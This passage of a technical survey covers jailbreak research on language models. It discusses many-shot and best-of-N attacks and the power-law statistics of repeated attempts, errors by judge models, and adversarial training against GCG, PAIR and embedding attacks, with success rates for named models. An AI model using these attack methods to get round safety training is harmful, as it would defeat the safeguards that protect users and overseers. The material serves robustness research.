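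In prompts of about 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best when the request came first and much less well when it came last. It was also much less effective when random web code replaced the related text. Length alone therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws attention away from the request, and that in most safety training examples the refusal immediately follows the request. They didn't test either explanation directly.

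A Bayesian could reply that harmless questions with answers are evidence for a behaviour such as "answer every question". *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lends this some support. In prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, harmless questions and answers weakened the refusals of Llama chat models at least as much as harmful ones did. But continuous prose and meaningless Latin-like filler also weakened refusals, though neither contains a pattern of compliance to learn from.

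Kim and colleagues also filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack's success depended mainly on prompt length, not the number of examples. Success often rose at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Neither the Bayesian law nor a simple power law predicts this curve.

Those experiments are confounded because most of the prompts also told the model to play a secret role, which is itself a jailbreak technique. When the prompts used a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, except near the maximum length. The long text may have weakened the models' resistance to role play rather than causing the jailbreak on its own. Anil and colleagues' discrimination examples also failed on deception requests, which is further evidence that a long prompt isn't always enough.

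The base version of Llama-3.1-8B behaved as the Bayesian account predicts. Harmful examples made it more likely to give harmful answers, and harmless ones did not. The chat version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues tested only this pair of models, but the result suggests that safety training can add a sensitivity to prompt length.

Long contexts don't always make models refuse less. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that in models acting as agents, long contexts shifted refusal rates unpredictably and made some models refuse more. Some of those refusals may have nothing to do with safety training, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

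### Defences and the slope

Contrary to the earlier result, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that fine-tuning can flatten the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a suitable reply, and others were ordinary conversations or harmless tasks that the model had to learn from examples. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers, and half used imitations, which an attacker might try if the software removed the real ones.

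When the examples showed a chatbot insulting the user, training changed the fitted slope from −0.013 to +0.001, so additional examples no longer made insults more likely. With 48 examples in the prompt, judges rated 97 to 100 percent of the trained model's replies appropriate, compared with 3 to 4 percent before training. The trained model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. At least in this model, developers could reduce the harmful use of in-context learning without losing the ability.

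On one set of harmful questions, the slope was still −0.011 after training, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples. They could not test this because their prompts held at most about 50 examples. They think their training generalized better than Anil and colleagues' because it included the imitation markers. The difference could also come from their model, which is smaller and may learn less from long prompts.

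Defences that change only the prompt have had very uneven results. In tests by Anil and colleagues, a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded 61 percent of the time. Putting examples of refusals first reduced this to 54 percent, while putting warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2 percent.

Chen and colleagues found that the position of a single refusal example has a similar effect. The table gives success rates for a 32-example attack on Llama-3.1-8B.

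| Position of the refusal example | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 |
| Middle | 42.5 |
| After the final request | 4.2 |

The Bayesian law can't explain this table. It multiplies the evidence from all the examples, so their order makes no difference, and one refusal should cancel only a few examples of compliance. A refusal in the last position may have more effect because it comes immediately before the reply. Qi and colleagues saw a comparable effect when they supplied the first words of a refusal to models without safety training.

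Chen and colleagues instead compare the examples to temporary fine-tuning, in which each example shifts the activations as a small training step would. Consistent with this, the activation for a fixed harmful request moved steadily towards those of harmless requests as they increased the number of examples from 1 to 16. But their formula for the shift averages over the examples, so adding more of the same kind would not increase the shift unless the step size also grew. The formula also adds the effects of harmful and safe examples, so it does not explain why an example's position matters.

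With the refusal in the last position, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 4.2 percent on four models as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. The defence may have stopped additional examples from making a harmful reply more likely, but success rates this low can't establish that. The probability could still be rising with each example while remaining too small to produce many successes, which is why Anil and colleagues measured probabilities directly.

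## What repeated attempts reveal about the chance of failure

A chatbot that has refused a request a hundred times may still answer it on the next attempt, because the software draws each token of the reply at random. Suppose a request has a chance q of getting a harmful reply on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that N attempts all fail is then

(1 − q)^N.

If q, the chance that a single attempt produces a harmful reply, is 0.1 percent, then 1,000 attempts produce at least one harmful reply 63 percent of the time. A safety test that tries each request once would rarely detect the problem.

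### Best-of-N sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested how often an attacker can succeed by repeating a request. Their program makes random changes to the request's spelling and capitalization, leaving it readable, and sends it to a chatbot. It repeats this until a judge model rates a reply as harmful or N attempts have failed. The program uses no gradients and does not use earlier attempts to choose later ones.

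With up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 78 percent of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89 percent of the requests to GPT-4o, both models from 2024. A single unaltered attempt succeeded on 0.6 percent of the requests to Claude. The researchers read every reply that the judge flagged and did not count the false alarms.

The attack benefits from randomness in both the request and the reply. With 500 attempts, altering the text made success 3.5 to 22 times as common on three models as resending the same text. Randomness in the reply matters less. The attack still worked, though less well, when temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, was set to 0 so that the software picked the most likely token. When the researchers sent successful prompts again at the normal temperature of 1, they got another harmful reply only about 30 percent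 of the time.

For most models, the success rate after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = C · N^(−ν).

When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is about equal to the share of requests on which every attempt has failed. With ν = 0.3, that share halves each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. Curves fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the success of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they underestimated the most successful attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking also follows a power law, but each added example changes the chance of a harmful reply, while repeated attempts leave that chance the same.

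### How hard requests slow the decline

A power law is surprising, because the formula for a single request gives an exponential decline. If every request has a 1 percent chance per attempt, only 0.7 percent of requests survive 500 failed attempts. If half of the requests have a 0.01 percent chance instead, 48 percent of all requests survive. This change only halves the average chance per attempt, and if every request had that average chance, 8 percent would survive. The survival rate can't be calculated from the average alone, because nearly all the survivors are the requests with the lower chance.

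Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when such a mixture produces a power law. Let S(N) be the share of requests that survive N attempts:

S(N) = average of (1 − q)^N over all requests.

They proved that S(N) falls as N^(−ν) if the density of requests with chance q is proportional to q^(ν−1) near zero. This is because requests that survive N attempts mostly have a chance below about 1/N, and the share of such requests is proportional to (1/N)^ν. In the simplest case, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, S(N) is 1/(N + 1). Under mild conditions, a power law also implies a density of this form.

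The data from Hughes and colleagues fit this explanation. With repeated attempts, the chance of failure fell exponentially on each request, but the average across requests fell as a power law. For Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every request to that model, so no nearly impossible requests slowed the decline.

The exponent ν therefore depends on the set of requests as well as the model. Hughes and colleagues found that the same requests tended to be hard for different models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Adding a few almost impossible requests to a test could make a model look much more resistant to repeated attempts.

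### Three accounts of the hardest requests

Three theories from 2026 make different assumptions about how the chances are distributed near zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density near zero has the form that Schaeffer and colleagues require, so failures follow a power law. If ν and b are the two parameters, then for large N

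S(N) ≈ [Γ(ν + b) / Γ(b)] · N^(−ν),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The researchers estimate ν from the number of successes on each request in n attempts, then extrapolate from the measured survival:

S(N) ≈ S(n) · (n/N)^ν.

If 40 percent of requests survive 100 attempts and ν is 0.4, about 16 percent should survive 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points because it assumes that a request that survives 100 attempts will survive every later one.

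Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, suffixes written by a specially trained model worked better than random spelling changes at the first attempt. The spelling changes were ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the suffixes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that many conclusions drawn from comparing attack success rates are based on quantities that aren't comparable or are poorly measured.

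Halder and colleagues allow for a different kind of decline:

S(N) ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is 0 and the formula is a power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failure, μ is above 0 and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With a minimum chance of 1 percent, μ is about 0.01, so the exponential factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00005 after 1,000.

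They derive both cases from a spin glass, a physical model of many tiny magnets with random interactions. No arrangement satisfies all the interactions, so the system has many separate clusters of low-energy states. In their model, a reply is a string of values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, each +1 or −1, with

p(reply | prompt) proportional to exp(−β · energy),

where the prompt sets the random interactions that determine the energy, and a larger β favours low-energy replies more strongly. Some of the clusters count as unsafe, and an adversarial suffix acts like a magnetic field pulling towards them. A weak field leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every prompt a minimum chance of failure.

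Adding optimized text to requests produced a faster, roughly exponential decline in failures on Llama-3.2-3B, while the decline on a stronger OpenAI model still followed a power law. This is only weak evidence for the spin-glass model, because the formula follows from the assumption about the safest requests, and any mechanism that gives those requests a minimum chance of failure would produce the same curve.

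Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, borrows from another part of physics, the theory of particles that escape from traps by random thermal motion. The chance that one reply to an altered request is harmful is

p = exp(−α − η/T), up to a maximum of 1.

T is the sampling temperature. The barrier α is fixed for each request, however the attacker alters the wording. The barrier η varies between alterations of the same request, following an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, so low values are more common than high ones. With α = 2, η = 1 and T = 1, the chance is 5 percent. Raising η to 4 reduces it to 0.25 percent.

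Requests differ in both α and β. Biroli assumes that α and log β are normally distributed across requests, which gives the model five parameters: two means, two spreads and a correlation. Averaging over alterations gives each request an overall chance of

q = e^(−α) · βT / (1 + βT).

The total barrier, E = −log q, is then approximately normal. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with E above about log N. The upper tail of a normal distribution falls off increasingly fast, so the exponent ν should keep growing, roughly in proportion to log N. A power law fitted to early attempts would therefore overestimate how many requests remain unsuccessful later.

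### What would tell the accounts apart

Biroli fitted the trap model's five parameters on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For two Qwen chat models, the fit used 100 alterations of each of 400 requests to predict survival after up to 10,000 alterations. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. With a stricter judge, the trap model's error fell to a factor of at most 1.1.

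Biroli sampled 300 replies to each of the 100 alterations, so the fit used 30,000 replies per request to predict the outcome of 10,000. This is a good test of the curve's shape, but it doesn't show that a small test can replace a large one.

The clearest evidence against a fixed power law comes from the larger Qwen model, where the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Under the stricter judge it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request accounted for more than half of the survival in that range, so a few unusually hard requests can't explain the rise.

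With more attempts, the size of the test set starts to affect how failures decline. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once that is the only request likely to have resisted every attempt, failures decline exponentially, as they do for any single request. Biroli argues that this could explain the change that Halder and colleagues reported. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential decline began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

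| Account | Chances of the hardest requests | Decline in failures | Effect of testing more requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Approach zero as a power law | Constant exponent | Power law lasts longer |
| Halder and colleagues, strong attack | Stay above a fixed minimum | Eventually exponential | Exponential decline starts at about the same point |
| Biroli | Approach zero, with very low chances rarer | Exponent rises slowly | Exponential decline starts later |

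Judging by the last column, the most useful experiment would be to repeat a strong suffix attack on larger and larger sets of requests. Biroli used only random noise and random spelling changes, and says that the model doesn't cover searches such as GCG. The finite-set explanation is therefore plausible for the results of Halder and colleagues but untested on their kind of attack.

All three accounts concern the requests that take the most attempts to produce a failure. A company that answers billions of queries also needs to know about the prompts most likely to cause one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of these prompts from the ten riskiest in a test. They found that −log q falls roughly as a power of n, where q is the chance that the riskiest of n prompts produces a harmful reply. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has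 a 0.1 percent chance of producing one and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. The riskiest of 100,000 should then have a chance of about 13 percent.

In misuse tests on Claude models, researchers used the riskiest prompts in a set of 900 to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. This method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a curve fitted to all the prompts in the test. A distribution that describes typical prompts well can still be wrong about the extremes, so extrapolations from the Beta and trap models also need caution.

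### When the judge is wrong

Repeating an attack gives the judge more chances to err, as well as the model. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless replies, then with 1,000 attempts per request it will report at least one jailbreak on about 63 percent of requests, even if the model never fails. With 10,000 attempts, it will do so on almost all of them.

To measure the judges' errors, Biroli labelled 500 replies from the smaller Qwen model by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14 percent of the replies flagged by Granite Guardian, the judge used for Biroli's main results, were harmful. Of the replies flagged by the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 79 percent were harmful. When both judges flagged a reply, it was harmful 88 percent of the time.

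Of the harmful replies that at least one judge had flagged, Granite caught 85 percent and HarmBench, the stricter judge, caught 30 percent. Of 96 replies that neither had flagged, three were harmful. The experiment produced 4 million replies, and neither judge had flagged 3.8 million of them. At that rate, both judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful replies, roughly four times as many as they caught. Three replies are a small basis for an estimate, but even at the low end of Biroli's confidence interval, about 1 percent, the judges would have missed more harmful replies than they caught.

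False alarms from the judge alone could also change a power law into an exponential. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 labelled replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite flagged about 1.4 percent of all replies to these requests, so the model would seem to fail on nearly every request within a few hundred attempts. A steady rate of false alarms gives each request a minimum apparent chance of failure, which is the condition for exponential decline in the theorem of Halder and colleagues. The rising exponent on the larger Qwen model is more secure because it appeared under both judges.

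*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem across four models and five ways of eliciting harmful replies. People labelled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged and rated only 1,437 (22 percent) as harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. These results don't show how well judges perform on all replies, because the study left out those the first judge had not flagged, many of them plain refusals that any judge would recognize.

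In one of the study's comparisons, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after correction. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that are harmful. This may understate the success of an attack that stops at the first flagged reply, since a search that ended in a false alarm might have succeeded if it had continued. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request. If 14 percent of flagged replies are harmful and the errors are independent, five of them have a 53 percent chance of including at least one real jailbreak.

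### Noise, planes and random replies

Biroli's experiments are closer to the image theories than most jailbreak research is. The main ones add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a request, much as researchers add noise to the pixels of a photograph. The trap model also assumes that a single plane in activation space separates safe from unsafe text, an idea related to the refusal direction.

One experiment matched a central prediction of the linear account, that a small change in the right direction has far more effect than random noise. Biroli trained a probe to predict, from the activations for an altered request, how likely a harmful reply was relative to other alterations of the same request. The probe explained 69 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that chance. Biroli then shifted the noise by one standard deviation in the direction the probe associated with harmful replies,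 which changed the noise overall by less than 2 percent. The rate of flagged replies rose from 5.6 to 16.4 percent. Shifting the noise the opposite way reduced the rate to 2.2 percent, while larger shifts in a random direction had almost no effect. Rates were much lower under the stricter judge but moved in the same directions.

The evidence for a single separating plane is weaker. Pushing the request's activations across the plane made harmful replies more common as measured by Granite, but had no clear effect as measured by HarmBench. The accurate predictions for 10,000 attempts aren't evidence for the plane, because they depend only on how the barriers are distributed across requests.

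Unlike a language model that samples its replies at random, an image classifier always gives the same picture the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. Adding fresh noise to the picture before each attempt can help. If the decision boundary is a flat plane at distance d from the picture and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, each attempt succeeds with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A plane 2.33 standard deviations away gives a 1 percent chance per attempt. Geometry alone can therefore explain why repeated alterations succeed, but not why the same prompt works on one attempt and fails on the next.

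A chatbot behaves most like a classifier at temperature 0, where Hughes and colleagues found that successful prompts tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever when resent. The trap model fails there. For any barrier above zero, η/T grows without limit as T approaches 0, so the formula predicts that the attack will almost never work, but best-of-N sampling still succeeded. Biroli tested temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, where the formula predicted the effect of temperature well. At temperature 0, as with images, a better description is a boundary that some alterations cross and others don't.

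## Whether training on attacks makes models robust, and how much is needed

Training a model on attacks is the obvious way to make it more robust, and it helps image classifiers. If Schmidt and colleagues' account of sample size also applies to chatbots, training them this way should take many examples, and the number should grow with the square root of the input dimension.

### Minimizing the worst case

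Adversarial training nests one optimization inside another. For each training request x, an inner step looks for the allowed attack δ that raises the model's loss the most. An outer step then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss under that attack:

minimize over θ: average over x of [maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ)].

For a chatbot, x + δ is a harmful request with an attack applied, and the loss usually has the form

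log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ).

Developers add a term that rewards good answers to harmless requests, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

Adversarial training has to find new attacks as the model's weights change. With pixels, finding an attack takes a few gradient steps, but with tokens it takes a search such as GCG. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation needed to train on token attacks and on embedding attacks. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needed 2,565 forward passes through the model for each attacked example, and one update of the weights took 26 minutes. With attacks on the embeddings, each found in ten gradient steps, an update took 3.2 seconds, and the whole training run needed at least 299 times fewer passes than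 R2D2.

### How much robustness carries over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters in this way. The attack could move each token's embedding by only 5 to 10 percent of the average embedding's length. Training still made all five models more resistant, on average, to GCG and to two methods that write more varied prompts, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. Fine-tuning one model on the same data without attacks did not make it more resistant, so the improvement depended on the attacks. Training with a single large gradient step worked about as well as training with ten. The linear account would predict this, because when a function is nearly linear and only small changes are allowed, one step of the maximum size finds almost the worst change.

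Across versions of one model, the loss under embedding attacks correlated strongly with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99). The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, so the correlation is based on very little data.

It is surprising that training with such a small radius is enough. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times the radius used in training. If real embeddings are roughly that far apart, training never included a change as large as swapping one token. Training may still work because embedding attacks and suffixes both push activations away from refusal, and the model learns to resist that push whatever causes it.

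*MIXAT* (2025) tests how far that protection extends. Its method perturbs the embeddings as before, but half of the training attacks start from a persuasive rewrite of the request instead of the plain request. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in percent. The first three columns of figures show the attack success rate on 40 harmful requests, and the last shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

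| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any of seven kinds of prompt | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Embedding attacks | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Both combined | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Both, plus some GCG suffixes | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

Training on embedding attacks stopped most GCG suffixes but did nothing against PAIR, and training on rewrites did the reverse. This is good evidence that embedding attacks and suffixes exploit the same weakness, and that persuasion mostly does not depend on it. The combined method also did better than simply alternating between the two kinds of training, which left 37.5 percent of requests open to at least one attack. On another 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, the combined method cost about $11, compared with $20 for embedding attacks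 alone and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG suffixes raised the cost to $80. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original Llama-3-8B, instead of renewing them during training, doubled the share of requests open to at least one attack to 52.5 percent.

Other studies found less separation between the two kinds of attack. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports that embedding training cut PAIR's success on Llama-3.1-8B from 41.8 to 5.0 percent. But the model also became much less useful. Its win rate in comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 86 to 46 percent, and a Mistral model's win rate fell from 91 to 16 percent. Some of the protection against PAIR may therefore come from the model refusing, or failing, more often in general.

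Standard tests of knowledge can miss this damage. In the *MIXAT* experiments, Llama-3-8B lost less than 3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, after embedding training, but it answered half as many harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that testers usually run MMLU without the tokens that mark a chat, so a model that refuses most chat requests can still score well. They also found that adversarially trained models had learned the wording of the training requests. The R2D2 model, for example, refused the request "Tell me a story" but answered harmful requests that began with "Could you please".

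Different papers can even rank the same defences in opposite orders. On the Zephyr models, Xhonneux and colleagues report that the PAIR attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after R2D2 training and 10 percent after embedding training. *MIXAT* reports 7.5 percent after R2D2 training and 42.5 percent after embedding training for the released versions of what appear to be the same models.

### A theory of training on embeddings

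Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation of the carry-over. They study in-context regression with a one-layer linear transformer, much like the model that Anwar and colleagues attacked, but add a matrix that turns each input into an embedding. During training, an attacker may move every embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last M of N inputs by up to ρ each. The error under attack is then at most of the order of

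(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant,

where the σs are the factors by which the embedding matrix stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger ε in training lowers this bound.

Training on embeddings should help in this model. If the matrix stretches no direction by more than σ₁, moving an input by at most ρ moves its embedding by at most σ₁ρ, so a ball of that radius around the embedding covers every such attack. In a chatbot, the small ball used in training probably contains no other token. The experiments are therefore still puzzling, because the theorem explains a case in which training includes the test attacks, and the chatbot's training seems not to include them.

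Fu and Wang also used the theory to design a penalty that evens out the σs. The penalty improved the balance between robustness and usefulness on some models, but changing its strength fivefold made little consistent difference. These results weakly support the role the theory gives to the embedding matrix.

### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attacks

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the suffixes used in training need to be. They also analyze a one-layer linear transformer that learns regression from N examples in its prompt. The attacker appends M further examples, correctly labelled at first, and then shifts each one's input by up to ε. If training uses suffixes of length M_train and the attacker uses length M_test, the error is at most of the order of

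d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴,

where d is the dimension of each example. An attack four times as long multiplies M_test² by 16, and so does doubling M_train for M_train⁴. To keep the last term constant, training suffixes therefore need to grow only as the square root of the attack's length. If 10-token suffixes were enough against attacks of 100 tokens, 20-token suffixes would be enough against attacks of 400.

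M_train and M_test appear with different powers because of how training protects this model. Attacks during training act like a penalty on large weights, and when the penalty dominates, the weights shrink in proportion to 1/M_train². The squared error that an attacker can cause scales with the square of the weights, and therefore with 1/M_train⁴. It also grows with M_test².

The proof assumes that ε is about √d, that no suffix is much longer than the original prompt, and that training starts from a special set of weights and continues indefinitely. Training minimizes an upper bound on the true loss, because the true loss is too hard to analyze. The result is also an upper bound, so it shows that short suffixes can be enough for the bound but doesn't show that even shorter ones would fail.

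The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful model. A model that ignored its examples and always answered 0 would be immune to every attack, and its error would be less than a quarter of the exact bound that Fu and colleagues prove, whatever the suffix lengths. Meeting the bound therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to resist attacks or to ignore the prompt. Chatbots that gain robustness by refusing harmless requests present a similar problem.

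Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained versions of each on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train at above 0.7 on every model. For other suffix attacks, the correlation was clear on some models and absent on others, partly because training had already cut the success rates of two of these attacks to almost zero. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30 percent.

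These results show that training on short suffixes protects against longer ones, but they don't show that the square root in particular is correct. Attack success should correlate with any quantity that rises with the attack's length and falls with the training length, including the plain ratio M_test/M_train. A better test would compare how well several such formulas fit.

Training on longer suffixes gave little extra protection against persuasion attacks. On Vicuna, training on 5-token suffixes cut the success rate of PAIR, one such attack, from 84 to 53 percent, while training on 50-token suffixes cut it to 55 percent.

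### How many examples robust refusal takes

The square roots in this theorem and in the image result apply to different quantities. Schmidt and colleagues count training examples, while Fu and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of them and vary the length of the attack within each one. If every attacker-controlled token added the same number of dimensions to the input, then under the image result, an attack four times as long would require twice as many training examples rather than longer ones.

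In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) apply the sample-size account to chatbots. They argue that existing methods train models on strong attacks, but for too few requests, so the models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. To get more varied requests, they gave a harmful reply to a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, and had it write prompts that might have led to that reply. Such prompts succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 88 percent of requests after embedding training and on 77 percent after the combined training that includes GCG suffixes.

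They then trained on prompts of this kind, with embedding attacks added. As they increased the number of different prompts for each harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54 to 22 percent, or by about a fifth with each doubling. This test favours their method, because the training prompts and the attack come from the same procedure. Against a set of five attacks, the trained model still failed on 36 percent of requests, compared with 88 percent after embedding training alone.

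The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour stopped 78 percent of attacks, compared with 39 percent for the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective prompt stopped 46 percent. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, giving harder adversarial examples more weight in training.

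Varied prompts did not replace the inner optimization. Best-of-N sampling succeeded 88 percent of the time against a model trained on the diffusion prompts without embedding attacks, and 0 percent of the time when training included them. So training needs to cover a broad range of requests and include strong attacks around each one. The sample-size account addresses the need for broad coverage, but these experiments didn't test its central prediction that the number of examples needed grows with the dimension of the attack.

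Nobody appears to have proved a lower bound on the number of examples that robust refusal requires. The theorems about in-context regression give upper bounds on error. Hu and colleagues cite the image theorem as a reason to expect that robust refusal needs many examples, but they don't prove this for text. A proof would need a precise definition of a harmful reply, a limit on what the attacker may write and a description of how requests are distributed, and researchers haven't agreed on any of these.

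### What model size adds

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of model size and adversarial training separately. Most of their experiments turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or labelling film reviews, so no judge was needed to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The Pythia models they tested ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

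Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but they had been through safety training, so size was not the only influence.

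Adversarial training worked quickly at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Each round added only 200 new attacked examples, so the first five used about 1,000, compared with the 20,000 ordinary examples used to train the models on the task. This is far less data than the image theory suggests is needed, although the models were trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

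Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. If embedding size mattered in the way image dimension does, larger models should have needed more examples, since their embeddings are larger. Pretraining may explain why they needed fewer, because a model that already represents the text well has less to learn from each attack.

Training on adversarial suffixes protected models less when the attacker put the tokens elsewhere in the text. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the tokens were placed 90 percent of the way through, but smaller models gained much less. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start. Training on suffixes may never expose a model to the way a prefix changes the activations of the text after it.

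Howe and colleagues also found that, for every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2 percent success rate by less than doubling the compute used for the attack. On a plot of attack compute against training compute with logarithmic axes, this gives a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the training compute would force the attacker only to double the attack compute.

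The curves for larger models started higher, meaning that attacks on them needed more compute for the same training compute. If that continued, defence could eventually need less compute than attack. But this projection is based only on classifiers and one kind of search.

### An argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no amount of safety training can rule out jailbreaks. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous task, and a query that asks about it, and let the attacker change only the query. For a harmful concept with n possible replies, a model's behaviour is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. The behaviour counts as harmful if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least p. An attacker who can move the list by a distance of up to ε then succeeds with a probability of at least

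1 − γ · [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))],

where Φ is the normal distribution function and a grows with the number of harmful replies. This is the concentration argument for images applied to outputs. When n is large, most of the possible lists are harmful or close to a harmful one.

The attacker hardly matters in typical cases. Suppose there are 10,001 possible replies, 1,000 of them are harmful, and p is 1 percent. Then a is roughly 90, and Φ is almost exactly 1 even when ε is 0. A randomly chosen list of probabilities would give harmful replies about 10 percent of the total, so nearly every such list is harmful before any attack.

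γ accounts for the difference between trained models and random lists. It measures how much more densely the models that training might produce are packed into the safe region beyond the attacker's reach than random lists would be. If training puts every model there, γ becomes so large that the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak falls to zero or below. For a single finished model in that region, γ is infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out training such a model. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the same difficulty with the concentration theorems for images when they measured how tightly real classes are packed.

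Su and colleagues make two other assumptions that need separate support. The first is that safety training leaves harmful replies possible. Best-of-N sampling supports this, but a possible reply can still have a probability far below p. The second is that the attacker can find queries that move the model's behaviour by ε towards harm, which is the ability adversarial training is meant to reduce. Wolf and colleagues similarly assume a persistent harmful component in their mixture theorem.

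Su and colleagues used their analysis to change preference training so that it no longer keeps the model close to its earlier replies to harmful requests. Attack success on HarmBench, averaged over 11 kinds of test including plain requests, fell from 42 to 37 percent. The fall is consistent with their view that ordinary training preserves harmful replies, but most attacks that had worked before still worked.
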